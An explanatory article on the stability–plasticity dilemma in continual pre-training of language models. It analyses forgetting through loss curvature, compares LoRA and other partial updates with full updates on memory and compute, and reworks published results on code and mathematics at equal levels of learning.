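# The stability–plasticity dilemma in low-cost continual pre-training

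## What is the stability–plasticity dilemma in continual pre-training?

The stability–plasticity dilemma is the difficulty of building a system that learns new material without losing what it learned earlier. In continual pre-training, a developer takes a finished language model and trains it further on new raw text, such as medical journals, Hungarian web pages or last year's news. The developer wants the model to learn the new material and still do everything it could before. Training all the weights of a large model on a large corpus costs a lot, so developers often update only a small part of the parameters, train on little text, or both. A common worry is that these savings upset the balance, so that a cheaply updated model forgets more for the same amount of learning. Testing that claim requires exact terms, because forgetting more is not the same as having a worse balance between learning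 and forgetting.

### Pre-training, continual pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) on the basis of the tokens before it. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, also known as weights, until the tokens that really do come next in a very large body of text get high probabilities. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, write the loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, as

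L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where T is the length of the text, wₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all positions. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.25, that position adds about 1.39 to the sum; at 0.5 it adds about 0.69. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers.

Continual pre-training uses this same loss on different text. Fine-tuning uses a similar loss, −(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ), but on paired data, where xᵢ is now a prompt and yᵢ is the response the model should give. Fine-tuning turns a base model, which mostly continues whatever text it receives, into one that follows instructions or holds a conversation.

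Continual pre-training and fine-tuning also differ in scale. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, ran both on Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. Their continual pre-training used up to 20 billion tokens of raw Python code or mathematical web pages. Their fine-tuning datasets held 73 million and 103 million tokens of questions with answers, which were much more like the test problems than the raw text was. Much of the literature on forgetting comes from fine-tuning. Given these differences, its results are only indirect evidence about continual pre-training. They may carry over, but this has to be checked.

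In either kind of training, the developer chooses which parameters to update. A full update trains all of them, while a partial update trains a subset, or a small set of added parameters, and leaves the rest frozen.

### Plasticity, stability and forgetting

Plasticity is how well a model learns new material under a given training budget. The definition includes the budget because almost any model will learn something from enough text. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge measure plasticity during continual pre-training in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). At intervals, they copy the model, train the copy on five billion tokens of Vietnamese (a language they kept out of the rest of the training), and record how fast the loss on unseen Vietnamese text falls. They then discard the copy and continue training the original.

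Stability is how well a model keeps the abilities and behaviour it had before an update. Forgetting is the measured loss of an old ability after the update. A model can have low plasticity without forgetting anything, and it can also forget when its plasticity is high.

Low plasticity can have two quite separate causes, which matters for cheap updating. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues study weights that have become harder to train after very long training. With a partial update the weights may be perfectly trainable, and the developer has simply allowed few of them to move. (Some authors use the word more loosely. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, call a network plastic if a single update can change its function considerably, whether or not it learns efficiently.)

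### Where the dilemma comes from

Stephen Grossberg, who built neural models of perception and memory, named the dilemma, and *Self-organizing map models of language acquisition* dates the term to the 1970s. He was thinking of brains, which learn new faces and words quickly throughout life without new memories wiping out old ones. His answer was adaptive resonance theory. *Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1993) traces the theory to a 1976 paper and describes the network models that grew out of it, whose learning stays stable for any sequence of inputs.

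Ordinary neural networks had no such protection, as Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989. They trained a network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones correctly. It even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which appeared in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, though most later authors call it catastrophic forgetting. In a second experiment, with lists of paired items, their network learned both lists easily when trained on them together. Mixing old training data, or a substitute for it, into the new data is now called replay.

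A network can also fail by being too stable. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) describe a continuum with catastrophic forgetting at one end and entrenchment at the other. In entrenchment, the items a network learned first become so fixed in its weights that it never learns later items as well. They criticize researchers for having treated the two effects as separate fields, a criticism that would also apply to a good deal of later work that reports only forgetting.

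### Why shared weights create the conflict

The stability–plasticity dilemma arises because a neural network uses the same weights for old and new inputs. In a lookup table, by contrast, a new entry goes into a new row and leaves the old rows unchanged. Each layer of a network multiplies a weight matrix W by a vector h of activations that the input produced in the layer below. If training adds a change ΔW to the weights, the layer's output changes by ΔWh. *PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) proves that if ΔWh is zero in every layer for every old input, the loss on those inputs does not change.

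This is hard to do. If the old data had never activated some unit, training could change the weights leading out of it without affecting the model's outputs on that data. But the more varied the old inputs, the fewer such changes are possible, and pre-training text is extremely varied. The new loss also doesn't steer training towards these changes, because its gradient (the list of slopes that determines how training moves each weight) comes only from the new text.

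How much damage a given change does depends on the shape of the old loss. Write d for the change in all the weights together. Around the finished model, the old loss after the change is approximately

L_old + g_old·d + ½ d′Hd,

where g_old is the gradient of the old loss and H is its curvature, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the loss bends in each direction. (The prime in d′ only turns the column of numbers into a row so that the product makes sense.) A well-trained model sits near the bottom of a valley in its old loss, so the slope g_old is close to zero and the middle term drops out. What remains is ½ d′Hd, and Mirzadeh and colleagues use this expression as their estimate of forgetting. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) has the same formula with the Fisher information matrix, a common substitute for H, in its place.

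The model has not yet trained on the new text, so the slope of the new loss is far from zero, and a small step downhill lowers that loss by about the slope times the step. This gain grows in proportion to the step, while the rise in the old loss grows with the square of the step, so very small updates do almost no harm to old abilities.

The argument rests on two assumptions, and either can fail. One is that the slope of the old loss is near zero. Where it isn't, the old and new gradients can point in similar or opposing directions. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) tests for this by measuring the angle between the proposed step and the direction that lowers the old loss. If the angle is no more than 90 degrees, a small step is unlikely to raise the old loss. At an exact minimum of the old loss, the slope is zero, so there is no angle to measure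 and the effect of a small step depends on the curvature.

The approximation also assumes a small step. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that for larger steps it "can be arbitrarily bad", though they argue that large networks tend to have well-behaved losses around their minima. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) limits its own version to changes small enough for the expansion to hold, and a long run of continual pre-training may well exceed that limit. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested their estimate on classifiers of handwritten digits, so for language models the formula explains a mechanism but does not predict how much a particular run will forget.

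### An example with two weights

This example uses a model with only two weights. The old loss has a curvature of 10 in the first weight and 1 in the second, with no interaction between them, so H = diag(10, 1). The gradient of the new loss is (1, 1), so a small downhill move in either weight reduces the new loss equally. All the steps below are downhill.

Moving both weights by 0.1 lowers the new loss by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and raises the old loss by ½(10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01) = 0.055. If the first weight is frozen, the second has to move by 0.2 to lower the new loss by the same amount. This raises the old loss by ½ × 1 × 0.04 = 0.02, less than half as much as moving both. If the second weight is frozen instead, the first has to move by 0.2, which raises the old loss by ½ × 10 × 0.04 = 0.2, nearly four times as much as moving both.

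| What moves | Step on first weight | Step on second weight | Gain on new loss | Cost on old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| First only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both, in the cheapest mix | 0.018 | 0.182 | 0.2 | 0.018 |

So a partial update can improve or worsen the trade-off, depending on which part of the model the developer trains. The second and third rows have the same number of trained weights, but their costs differ by a factor of ten.

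In the last row, the update that gains 0.2 with the smallest increase in old loss moves both weights, the second ten times as far as the first. The general rule is to multiply the new gradient by the inverse of the old curvature. A full update can make any change that a partial one can, so its best case can't be worse. If a partial update does better in practice, it is because ordinary training follows the new gradient and ignores the old curvature, and freezing happened to block a direction that would have raised the old loss sharply. Computing the best direction exactly is impractical for a real model because H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so *CGaLore* (2026), a method for adapting speech recognition models, uses an approximation of the rule.

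Cosentino measures the risk of training a given set of directions by its restricted curvature, the largest value of d′Hd among all changes d of length one that the set permits. Worst-case forgetting for a small update is at most half the restricted curvature times the squared length of the update. In the example, the restricted curvature is 10 for both weights together, 10 for the first alone and 1 for the second alone. Freezing weights can never raise the restricted curvature, but this doesn't guarantee that partial updates are safer. The bound compares updates of equal length, and an update with fewer directions available may have to be longer to learn the same amount. Training the first weight alone moves it 0.2, while training both takes a combined length of only 0.14, so the first weight alone does worse despite having the same restricted curvature.

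The gain of 0.2 is a first-order estimate, which treats the new loss as a straight slope. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) also corrects for the curvature of the new loss. If that curvature is 2 in each weight, moving both weights by 0.1 gains 0.18 instead of 0.2, and moving one of them by 0.2 gains only 0.16. The difference grows as the weights move further. Moving one weight alone can never gain more than 0.25, however long it trains, while moving both can gain up to 0.5. Updating only some of the weights may therefore limit how far the new loss can fall, even when those weights are well chosen.

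### LoRA, the usual partial update

Most partial updates of language models do not pick out individual weights. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for fine-tuning and which others have since applied to continual pre-training. For each weight matrix that the developer wants to adapt, LoRA sets

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here W₀ is the m × n matrix from pre-training. It stays frozen, as does every other matrix in the model that has no B and A of its own. Training changes only B, which is m × r, and A, which is r × n. The rank r is usually tiny compared with m and n. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. The constant α sets the strength of the update. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and training begins from exactly the old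 model.

Although LoRA freezes the original weights W₀, the adapted matrix W can differ from W₀ in all 16.8 million entries, because the product BA generally has a non-zero number in every position. The rank r limits the number of independent directions in the update. A reduces the layer's input to r numbers and B spreads them over the output, so the update depends on the input only through those r numbers. A higher rank loosens this limit, and Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA on all the matrices, with a high enough rank, roughly recovers the expressiveness of full training.

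The formula does not require the r directions to be flat for the old loss. Training adjusts both B and A, so the directions depend on what fits the new data. In the two-weight example, LoRA limits how many weights can move, but the new text determines which ones do. Cosentino's method instead puts a small trainable matrix between two frozen ones. It computes the frozen matrices beforehand from the pre-trained weights, in the hope of keeping the update away from the steep directions.

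### The trade-off curve

Training less reduces forgetting, but it also reduces how much the model learns. Halving the steps in the first row of the table, where both weights move, cuts forgetting from 0.055 to about 0.014, which is below the 0.02 in the second row. It also halves the gain, from 0.2 to 0.1. Training the second weight alone would have achieved the same 0.1 gain with forgetting of only 0.005.

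Methods should be compared at the same level of new learning. A method's trade-off curve is the set of best retention scores it can reach at each level of new learning. Training for longer, or with a higher learning rate, usually makes the model learn more and forget more, which moves it along the same curve. A different method may have a different curve. In the example, forgetting is 0.5 times the square of the gain when only the second weight moves, 1.375 times when both move equally, and 5 times when only the first moves, so the three curves can be ranked.

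A method has a worse trade-off if its whole curve is shifted, so that the model keeps less of its old ability at the same level of new learning. A model that has learned less and forgotten less than another may be on a better curve, a worse one or the same one, and a single pair of scores is not enough to tell which. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that models which change less forget less, so they train models with each method for many lengths of time, from 0.25 to 20 billion tokens in continual pre-training, and plot each model's learning score against its score on old abilities.

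The curves in such plots can cross, in which case one method is better for a light update and the other for a heavy one. A curve can also end early because the method never reaches higher levels of new learning. A developer who needs those levels can't use that method, even if it has good retention at lower ones. Finally, a curve includes only the runs that were carried out, and a badly chosen learning rate will put a method's results below the best trade-off it can achieve. Biderman and colleagues therefore searched over learning rates separately for each method before comparing them.

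### How researchers measure the two sides

The new-domain score measures learning, either by the loss on held-out text from the new domain or by the result of a test. Biderman and colleagues test code with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and mathematics with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The retention score measures old abilities in the same way. For this, they average three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science: HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. A retention score covers only what its tests cover, and three tests sample very little of what a language model can do. Also, the curvature argument concerns loss, and a small rise in loss may not change any answer on a test.

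Backward transfer measures retention as a change in score. For a sequence of tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it as the final score on a task minus the score right after training on it, averaged over all tasks but the last. With one old model and one update, this is the old-ability score after the update minus the score before it, so a fall from 0.65 to 0.60 is a backward transfer of −0.05. People call large negative values catastrophic forgetting, while positive values mean that training on the new material improved the old ability. A value near zero is ambiguous on its own. *MANGO* (2026), a study of image classifiers, warns that a method can achieve it through conservative updates that reduce plasticity.

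The same average can also result from very different numbers of changed answers. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before an update and 680 after it. It may have lost 20 correct answers and gained none, or lost 120 and gained 100. Backward transfer is −0.02 in both cases, but the second model has changed far more. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the answers lost (right before, wrong after) separately from the answers gained (wrong before, right after), arguing that knowing one fact does not make up for forgetting another. They call the share of gained answers "backward transfer", which is easily confused with the 2017 measure of the same name but can never be negative.

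Some of these switches come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random, and that its guesses before and after the update are independent. In the example, the model gets 300 four-option questions wrong before the update, which implies that about 100 of its right answers were lucky guesses. After the update, 32% of all answers are wrong, so about 32 of those lucky answers should turn wrong by chance. The same calculation gives 32 chance gains. Subtracting these chance switches from the observed losses and gains leaves 88 answers lost and 68 gained.

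A model that can no longer answer a question after an update may still hold the knowledge but fail to produce it for that kind of prompt. In that case, a better prompt may be enough, without more training. A model's behaviour can also change while every test score holds steady. For example, it may refuse fewer harmful requests, answer in another language, or repeat falsehoods that it used to correct. An unintended change of this kind is a behavioural shift. Accuracy on old tests usually doesn't reveal it, so it has to be measured separately.

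## What do partial updates and small corpora save?

A partial update mainly saves memory, while a small corpus saves compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a model with seven billion parameters, LoRA can cut the memory for weights and training state by almost 90%, but it cuts the operations per token by at most a third. Training on a twentieth of the text cuts total operations by 95% but doesn't change the memory requirement. Which saving matters more depends on whether a developer is short of memory or time on their GPUs (the processors used for training).

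### What each kind of partial update trains

Most partial updates were developed for fine-tuning, but they only determine which parameters training can change, so a developer can use any of them with raw text. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts them into additive methods, which train new modules; selective methods, which train some of the existing weights; reparameterized methods, such as LoRA; and hybrids.

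A developer using LoRA chooses the rank and which matrices to adapt. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has four large matrices in its attention module, which moves information between tokens, and three in its feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, while Biderman and colleagues adapted all seven. The variants LoRA+, PiSSA and QLoRA all keep the product BA. LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A, PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest directions of the old matrix, and QLoRA stores the frozen weights in about four bits each to save more memory.

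Orthogonal fine-tuning multiplies the old matrix by a trained rotation instead of adding something to it, so W = RW₀. A rotation preserves the lengths of the columns of W₀ and the angles between them. A full 4,096 × 4,096 rotation has over eight million free parameters, so in practice R consists of small blocks along the diagonal. With 32 × 32 blocks, R has about 63,000.

(IA)³ trains far fewer parameters. It rescales existing activations by multiplying them element by element with a learned vector. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, applied it to the keys and values in attention and to the inner activations of the feed-forward modules. On Llama-2-7B, that comes to 19,200 parameters per layer, or about 0.6 million in total.

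Li and Lee also tried freezing the first ten layers, the last ten, all the attention modules or all the feed-forward modules during continual pre-training, and trained the rest of the model in the ordinary way. These are partial updates only in a loose sense. Freezing attention, for example, still leaves more than four billion parameters to train, because feed-forward modules hold two-thirds of the weights in each layer.

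A developer can also freeze the old model and add new layers. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) describes a continual pre-training run that added eight layers to the 32 of Llama-2-7B, one after every four original layers, and trained only those eight. Each new layer begins as a copy of the layer below it, with its two output matrices set to zero. A layer adds its output to its input, so a layer with zero output passes its input on unchanged, and training starts from exactly the old model. The finished model has 40 layers, so it needs about a quarter more computation for every token. LoRA avoids this extra computation because a developer can add BA into W₀ after training.

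Sparse methods train individual weights, often scattered across the model. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Foundation Models* (2025) lists methods that train from 0.01% to 10% of the parameters. One of them, BitFit, trains only the bias terms, the constants that many networks add after a matrix multiplication. Llama-2's blocks have no bias terms, so BitFit would have nothing to train in them. Training scattered weights is also inefficient on GPUs, which multiply whole matrices. The usual way to get the gradient of a few entries is to compute the gradient of the whole matrix and discard most of it. Some hybrids therefore select whole matrices instead of individual weights. *EfficientLLM* (2025) describes one, SPT, that estimates which matrices matter most for the new task and applies LoRA only to those.

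### Memory

Training stores several numbers for every weight it changes. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. In mixed-precision training, most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, but the optimizer uses 32-bit ones. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight, and 4 for each of Adam's two averages. Llama-2-7B has 6.74 billion parameters, so a full update needs 108 GB of memory for these values.

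Each frozen weight needs only 2 bytes, so the whole model takes 13.5 GB. Each parameter that LoRA adds takes another 16 bytes. At rank r, LoRA adds r parameters for each input and each output of a matrix. Each layer has four matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and three of 4,096 × 11,008, so it gains 78,080 parameters per unit of rank, and the 32 layers together gain about 2.5 million. Rank 16 therefore trains 40 million parameters, or 0.6% of the model, and rank 256 trains 640 million. The same calculation applies to the other methods, except that an existing weight selected for training needs only 14 extra bytes, because its first 2 are already counted.

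| Update to Llama-2-7B | Trained parameters | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|
| Full update | 6.74 billion | 108 GB |
| All but the first ten layers | 4.7 billion | 79 GB |
| Attention modules only | 2.1 billion | 44 GB |
| Eight added blocks | 1.6 billion | 39 GB |
| LoRA on all seven matrices, rank 256 | 640 million | 24 GB |
| LoRA on all seven matrices, rank 16 | 40 million | 14 GB |
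| (IA)³ | 0.6 million | 13 GB |

Lowering the rank below 16 saves almost no more memory, because the frozen model takes up nearly all of it. The only way to save more is to store the frozen weights in fewer bits, as QLoRA does. At four bits each, they take up about 3.4 GB.

These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that training stores during the forward pass and uses again in the backward pass. Activations take more memory as the amount of text in each batch grows, and LoRA does little to reduce them. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and batches of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each, Rajbhandari and colleagues put activation memory at around 60 GB, more than twice the 24 GB that the weights and optimizer need. The real saving can therefore be much smaller than the table shows. When Biderman and colleagues measured peak memory on a machine with eight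 GPUs, LoRA lowered it by about 40% with small batches but only about 15% with large ones.

Training can also split the weights, gradients and optimizer state across several GPUs. Biderman and colleagues calculate that a full update of a 7B model over eight GPUs takes 14 GB on each, about as much as LoRA needs on a single GPU. A laboratory that already owns eight large GPUs therefore doesn't need LoRA to fit the update in memory. At 70 billion parameters, the full update takes 140 GB per GPU, more than the 80 GB on the GPUs they used, while LoRA takes about 19 GB.

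### Compute per token

Training does three computations for each weight and token. It uses the weight to compute the layer's output, passes the error signal back through the weight to the layer below, and computes the weight's own gradient. Each computation takes one multiplication and one addition, so a full update takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. LoRA skips the third computation for frozen weights. It still needs the second, because the error signal must pass back through the frozen matrices to reach the adapters in earlier layers. This leaves about 4 operations per frozen parameter per token, plus a little for the adapter matrices A and B.

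Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives the same ratio. For an N × N matrix, it counts 3N² multiply-adds for a full update and 2N² + 6NR for LoRA of rank R, so LoRA needs 2/3 + 2R/N as many. With N = 4,096, LoRA needs 67% as many multiply-adds as a full update at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256, so raising the rank from 16 to 256 loses over a third of the saving.

The saving also depends on which layers are frozen. If the first ten of 32 layers are frozen, along with the input embeddings below them, no error signal has to pass through those layers, and the average number of operations falls to about 4.75. Freezing the last ten layers reduces the average only to about 5.4, because the signal still has to pass through them. By the same count, training just the eight blocks added in LLaMA Pro saves only about an eighth of the operations needed for a full update of the original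 model.

Saving memory can also reduce LoRA's compute savings. Activation checkpointing, a common way to save memory, stores only some of the activations and recomputes the others during the backward pass. This adds roughly one more forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter. Full training then takes 8 operations per parameter and LoRA takes 6, so LoRA saves a quarter of the compute instead of a third.

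Actual running times vary more than you would expect from these counts. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, they processed 32.5 tokens per second per GPU with a full update and 43.1 with LoRA, which is about a quarter less time per token. Biderman and colleagues found LoRA about 15% slower than a full update at the same batch size. They adapted every matrix and used a standard software library without optimizing it, and they attribute part of the slowdown to the extra intermediate results that LoRA produces. A developer can therefore expect LoRA to save at most a third of the time, and with ordinary software it may save none.

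### Tokens and the total bill

The total compute is the cost per token times the number of tokens. *Llama 2* (2023) puts the original pre-training at 2 trillion tokens, and *Collaborative Hardware and Software Design in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) gives over 184,000 GPU-hours for the 7B model, on Nvidia's A100. If hours grow in proportion to tokens on the same hardware, continual pre-training costs the following:

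| Tokens | Share of original pre-training | Full update | LoRA, rank 16, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.05% | 92 GPU-hours | about 60 |
| 6 billion | 0.3% | 550 GPU-hours | about 370 |
| 20 billion | 1% | 1,840 GPU-hours | about 1,240 |

LoRA on 20 billion tokens takes about 13 times as much compute as a full update on one billion. Even a full update on 20 billion tokens takes only about ten days on eight GPUs, so memory may well limit a developer more than compute does.

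Published comparisons sometimes mix up the savings from partial updates with those from smaller corpora. *LLaMA Pro* presents its method as needing less compute than CodeLLaMA-7B, a full update for programming, and compares its 80 billion training tokens with CodeLLaMA's 500 billion. Most of the difference in compute comes from the smaller corpus, whose size doesn't depend on adding blocks.

Training compute depends on how many tokens the model processes, including repeats. In *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) adapted three models to Québec French by continual pre-training on only 86.6 million tokens. They went through the corpus up to six times and split it into 1,024-token chunks that started every 512 tokens, so nearly every token appeared in two chunks. Their longest runs therefore processed about a billion tokens, twelve times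 the size of the corpus.

### Choosing a smaller corpus

A developer who has more text than they have the compute to train on must choose which text to keep. Random sampling is the simplest method and preserves the mixture of the original collection. Quality filters are meant to improve on this. Some are simple rules that drop duplicates, very short pages, or pages full of menus and markup. Others are small classifiers trained to distinguish reference text, such as encyclopedia articles, from random web pages.

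Developers can also rank documents by perplexity, which is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token. An average loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model assigned equal probability to four tokens at each step. Very low perplexity often means boilerplate or text the model has already learned, and very high perplexity often means garbled text, so a developer may keep only the documents in the middle of the range. This is risky in continual pre-training because text from an unfamiliar field or dialect, which the model is supposed to learn, also has high perplexity.

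Selection by similarity starts from a sample of the target material, such as a few thousand medical abstracts. The developer turns every document in a large general collection into a vector, using either word counts or a neural network, and keeps the documents closest to the sample. This finds relevant text, but it may also narrow the corpus to the kinds of text in the sample.

Scoring text by perplexity also takes compute, though only for a forward pass, at about 2 operations per parameter per token. Scoring 20 billion tokens with the 7B model takes as much compute as a full update on 6.7 billion, so a developer who then keeps one billion for training uses most of the compute on selection. A scoring model with 100 million parameters would need about a seventieth of the compute to score the same tokens.

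For a language with little text, selecting data mostly means finding sources. Khan and colleagues gathered books, Wikipedia articles, news, interview transcripts, forum posts and comments. They cleaned the text only lightly to keep its dialect spellings. About 40% of the corpus was informal, and a classifier trained on standard French prose could well have removed much of that text.

### Cost per token and cost per unit learned

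All the savings so far are per token, and they can disappear if the model learns less from each token. If LoRA uses two-thirds as much compute per token as a full update, it saves compute overall only if it needs fewer than 1.5 times as many tokens to learn the same amount. At rank 256, the limit is about 1.26 times. Thinking Machines Lab expects LoRA to use less compute overall, but bases this on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning experiments, where LoRA with enough capacity learned as much per step as a full update. When Biderman and colleagues continued pre-training on code, their best LoRA model needed about five times as many tokens as a full update to reach a similar score.

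Small corpora raise the same problem. Halving the corpus halves the training cost, but how much less the model learns depends on which half the developer removes and how much of it repeats the half that remains.

### Who uses cheap updates, and why

Developers working on smaller languages often have little choice but to use small corpora and partial updates, because text and hardware are both scarce. Khan and colleagues list continual pre-training projects with 340 million tokens for Galician, 1.2 billion for Sorbian and 4.2 billion for Basque, though projects for Hindi and Vietnamese used 400 billion or more. A full update of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they adapted, would need about 128 GB of memory before activations, compared with about 17 GB for rank-16 LoRA. A small university laboratory is much more likely to own a GPU that can hold the LoRA run.

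Companies with plenty of hardware may still want LoRA for storage and serving. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35 TB, while one copy with 100 LoRA adapters takes up 354 GB. A server can also hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for different ones in the same batch, as long as they haven't been merged into the model's weights. The storage saving shrinks as the adapters' rank rises, and long training on raw text may need a high rank. For Llama-2-7B, an adapter stored in 16 bits takes up 80 MB at rank 16 and 1.3 GB at rank 256, which is about a tenth of the full model's size.

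## Do partial updates forget less, or only learn less?

In continual pre-training, LoRA forgets less than a full update mainly because it learns less. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Python code, LoRA retained slightly more than a full update at the same level of new learning, but it needed several times as much text to reach that level. On mathematical web pages, LoRA had no clear advantage in retention, and the full update reached scores that LoRA never did. Results from fine-tuning vary much more, with LoRA forgetting far less than a full update in some experiments and just as much in others. Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers set the learning rate and what they count as forgetting.

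### Code and mathematics as raw text

Biderman and colleagues compared a full update with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 on code and mathematics. They scored each method at eight training lengths, up to 20 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of each, so every score comes from a finished training run. Because they trained one model per setting, we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs.

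On code, the full update's HumanEval score rose from 0.152 after 0.25 billion tokens to 0.263 after 20 billion. LoRA ended at 0.224 with rank 256, 0.196 with rank 64 and 0.162 with rank 16. Retention, the average of the three tests of common sense and school science, was 0.545 for the full update after 20 billion tokens, compared with 0.617 for LoRA with rank 256, 0.626 with rank 64 and 0.635 with rank 16. So for the same amount of text, LoRA learned less and forgot less than the full update, and both differences were larger at lower ranks.

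In mathematics, by contrast, the full update learned far more than rank 256 and retained about as much. After 20 billion tokens, the full update scored 0.293 on GSM8K with a retention of 0.618, while rank 256 scored 0.202 with a retention of 0.616. Rank 16 scored between 0.152 and 0.165 at every training length, with no upward trend, so it seems to have learned nothing that GSM8K measures. It had the best retention, at 0.637, but probably because it learned so little.

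### Retention at equal learning

The appendix tables of Biderman and colleagues let readers compare the methods at equal learning by pairing runs with similar scores on the new material.

| Domain | LoRA run | New-domain score | Retention | Full-update run | New-domain score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Rank 256, 2 billion tokens | 0.159 | 0.639 | 0.5 billion tokens | 0.153 | 0.624 |
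| Code | Rank 64, 8 billion | 0.176 | 0.634 | 1 billion | 0.172 | 0.625 |
| Code | Rank 256, 8 billion | 0.208 | 0.630 | 4 billion | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Code | Rank 256, 20 billion | 0.224 | 0.617 | 4 billion | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Mathematics | Rank 256, 4 billion | 0.193 | 0.633 | 4 billion | 0.224 | 0.629 |
| Mathematics | Rank 256, 16 billion | 0.203 | 0.620 | 4 billion | 0.224 | 0.629 |

On code, LoRA keeps more of its old ability than the full update in every matched pair, by 0.009 to 0.031. When both had trained on 20 billion tokens, the gap between rank 256 and the full update was 0.072. When they had learned roughly the same amount, it was 0.018, so about three-quarters of LoRA's apparent advantage came from learning less. The remaining advantage is small. The matches are also approximate, and a single HumanEval problem changes the score by 0.006.

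LoRA's lead on code also appears early. After 0.25 billion tokens, retention was 0.625 for the full update and about 0.645 for LoRA. Retention then stayed flat until one billion tokens, while the HumanEval score kept rising. Much of the difference at equal learning therefore arose in the first few hundred training steps. A lower learning rate or a gentler start might have prevented this early loss in the full update. If so, LoRA's lead reflects that training schedule more than an advantage of partial updates.

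On mathematics, the full update scored higher after 4 billion tokens than LoRA ever did, and it had forgotten less than LoRA had after 16 billion. With less training, the two curves roughly overlap. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code and the full update for mathematics, but they doubt that their results establish a fundamental difference between the methods.

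The code results give little support for choosing a low rank to protect old abilities. Rank 16 scored 0.162 with a retention of 0.635 after 20 billion tokens, while rank 256 scored 0.159 with a retention of 0.636 after 4 billion. Lowering the rank seems to have moved the model back along much the same trade-off curve between learning and forgetting, and stopping a high-rank run early would have done the same with a fifth of the text.

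### The compute needed for equal learning

LoRA at rank 256 needed 20 billion tokens of code to match what the full update learned from 4 billion. At that rank, LoRA uses about 79% as much compute per token as the full update, so training on five times the tokens takes nearly four times the total compute. Even at two-thirds of the compute per token, the least LoRA could need, the total would be 3.3 times as high. On the hardware Meta used for Llama 2, the full update would take roughly 370 GPU-hours and LoRA 1,450. The gap in actual running time may be larger, since with the 15% slowdown that Biderman and colleagues measured, the LoRA run would take almost six times as long as the full update.

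In return, the developer gets 0.018 in retention. The 8-billion-token run is a better trade-off. It takes about 1.6 times the compute of the 4-billion-token full update, scores 0.01 lower on HumanEval (fewer than two problems), and keeps 0.031 more of the old ability. A laboratory with one GPU may have to use LoRA anyway, since the full update won't fit in memory. But a developer short of GPU time rather than memory would do better with a full update on less text, at least on these results.

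On mathematics there is no multiple to calculate at the higher levels, because no amount of LoRA training in the experiment got there. Rank 256 gained only 0.01 between 4 and 16 billion tokens, so quadrupling the compute bought almost nothing. (Whether LoRA had run out of capacity is a separate question.)

### The same comparison in fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming questions with answers, and here LoRA did much better. LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.498 on HumanEval after four passes through the data, with a retention of 0.631. The full update needed eight passes to reach 0.497, and its retention had by then fallen to 0.446. At nearly equal HumanEval scores, LoRA's retention was 0.185 higher, a lead about ten times as large as in continual pre-training on code.

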